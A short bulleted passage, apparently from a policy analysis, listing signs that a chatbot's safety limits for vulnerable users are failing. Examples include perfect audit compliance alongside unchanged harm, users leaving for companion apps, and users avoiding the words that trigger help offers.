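- **Perfect paperwork with unchanged harm.** The chatbot keeps to its limits in 99% of sampled conversations, but hospitals and families report as many cases as before. More audits of the limits won't help, because the limits aren't addressing the cause.
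- **Falling use among people who benefit.** If students and programmers start to leave, the limits are probably spilling over into ordinary conversations. If people who used the chatbot for comfort without any trouble leave, the 2% estimate of lost benefit was too low.
- **Rising use of substitutes.** The company can ask users who cancel where they are going, and ask those who stay whether they have also started using a companion app. It should pay most attention to people its software had flagged.
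- **Fewer users but more harm per user.** Mengesha and colleagues call this trend "concentrating". It may mean that the limits drove away people who were doing well and kept those who were not.
- **Fewer flags but no fewer emergencies.** Users may have learned which words bring up the offer of help and stopped using them.
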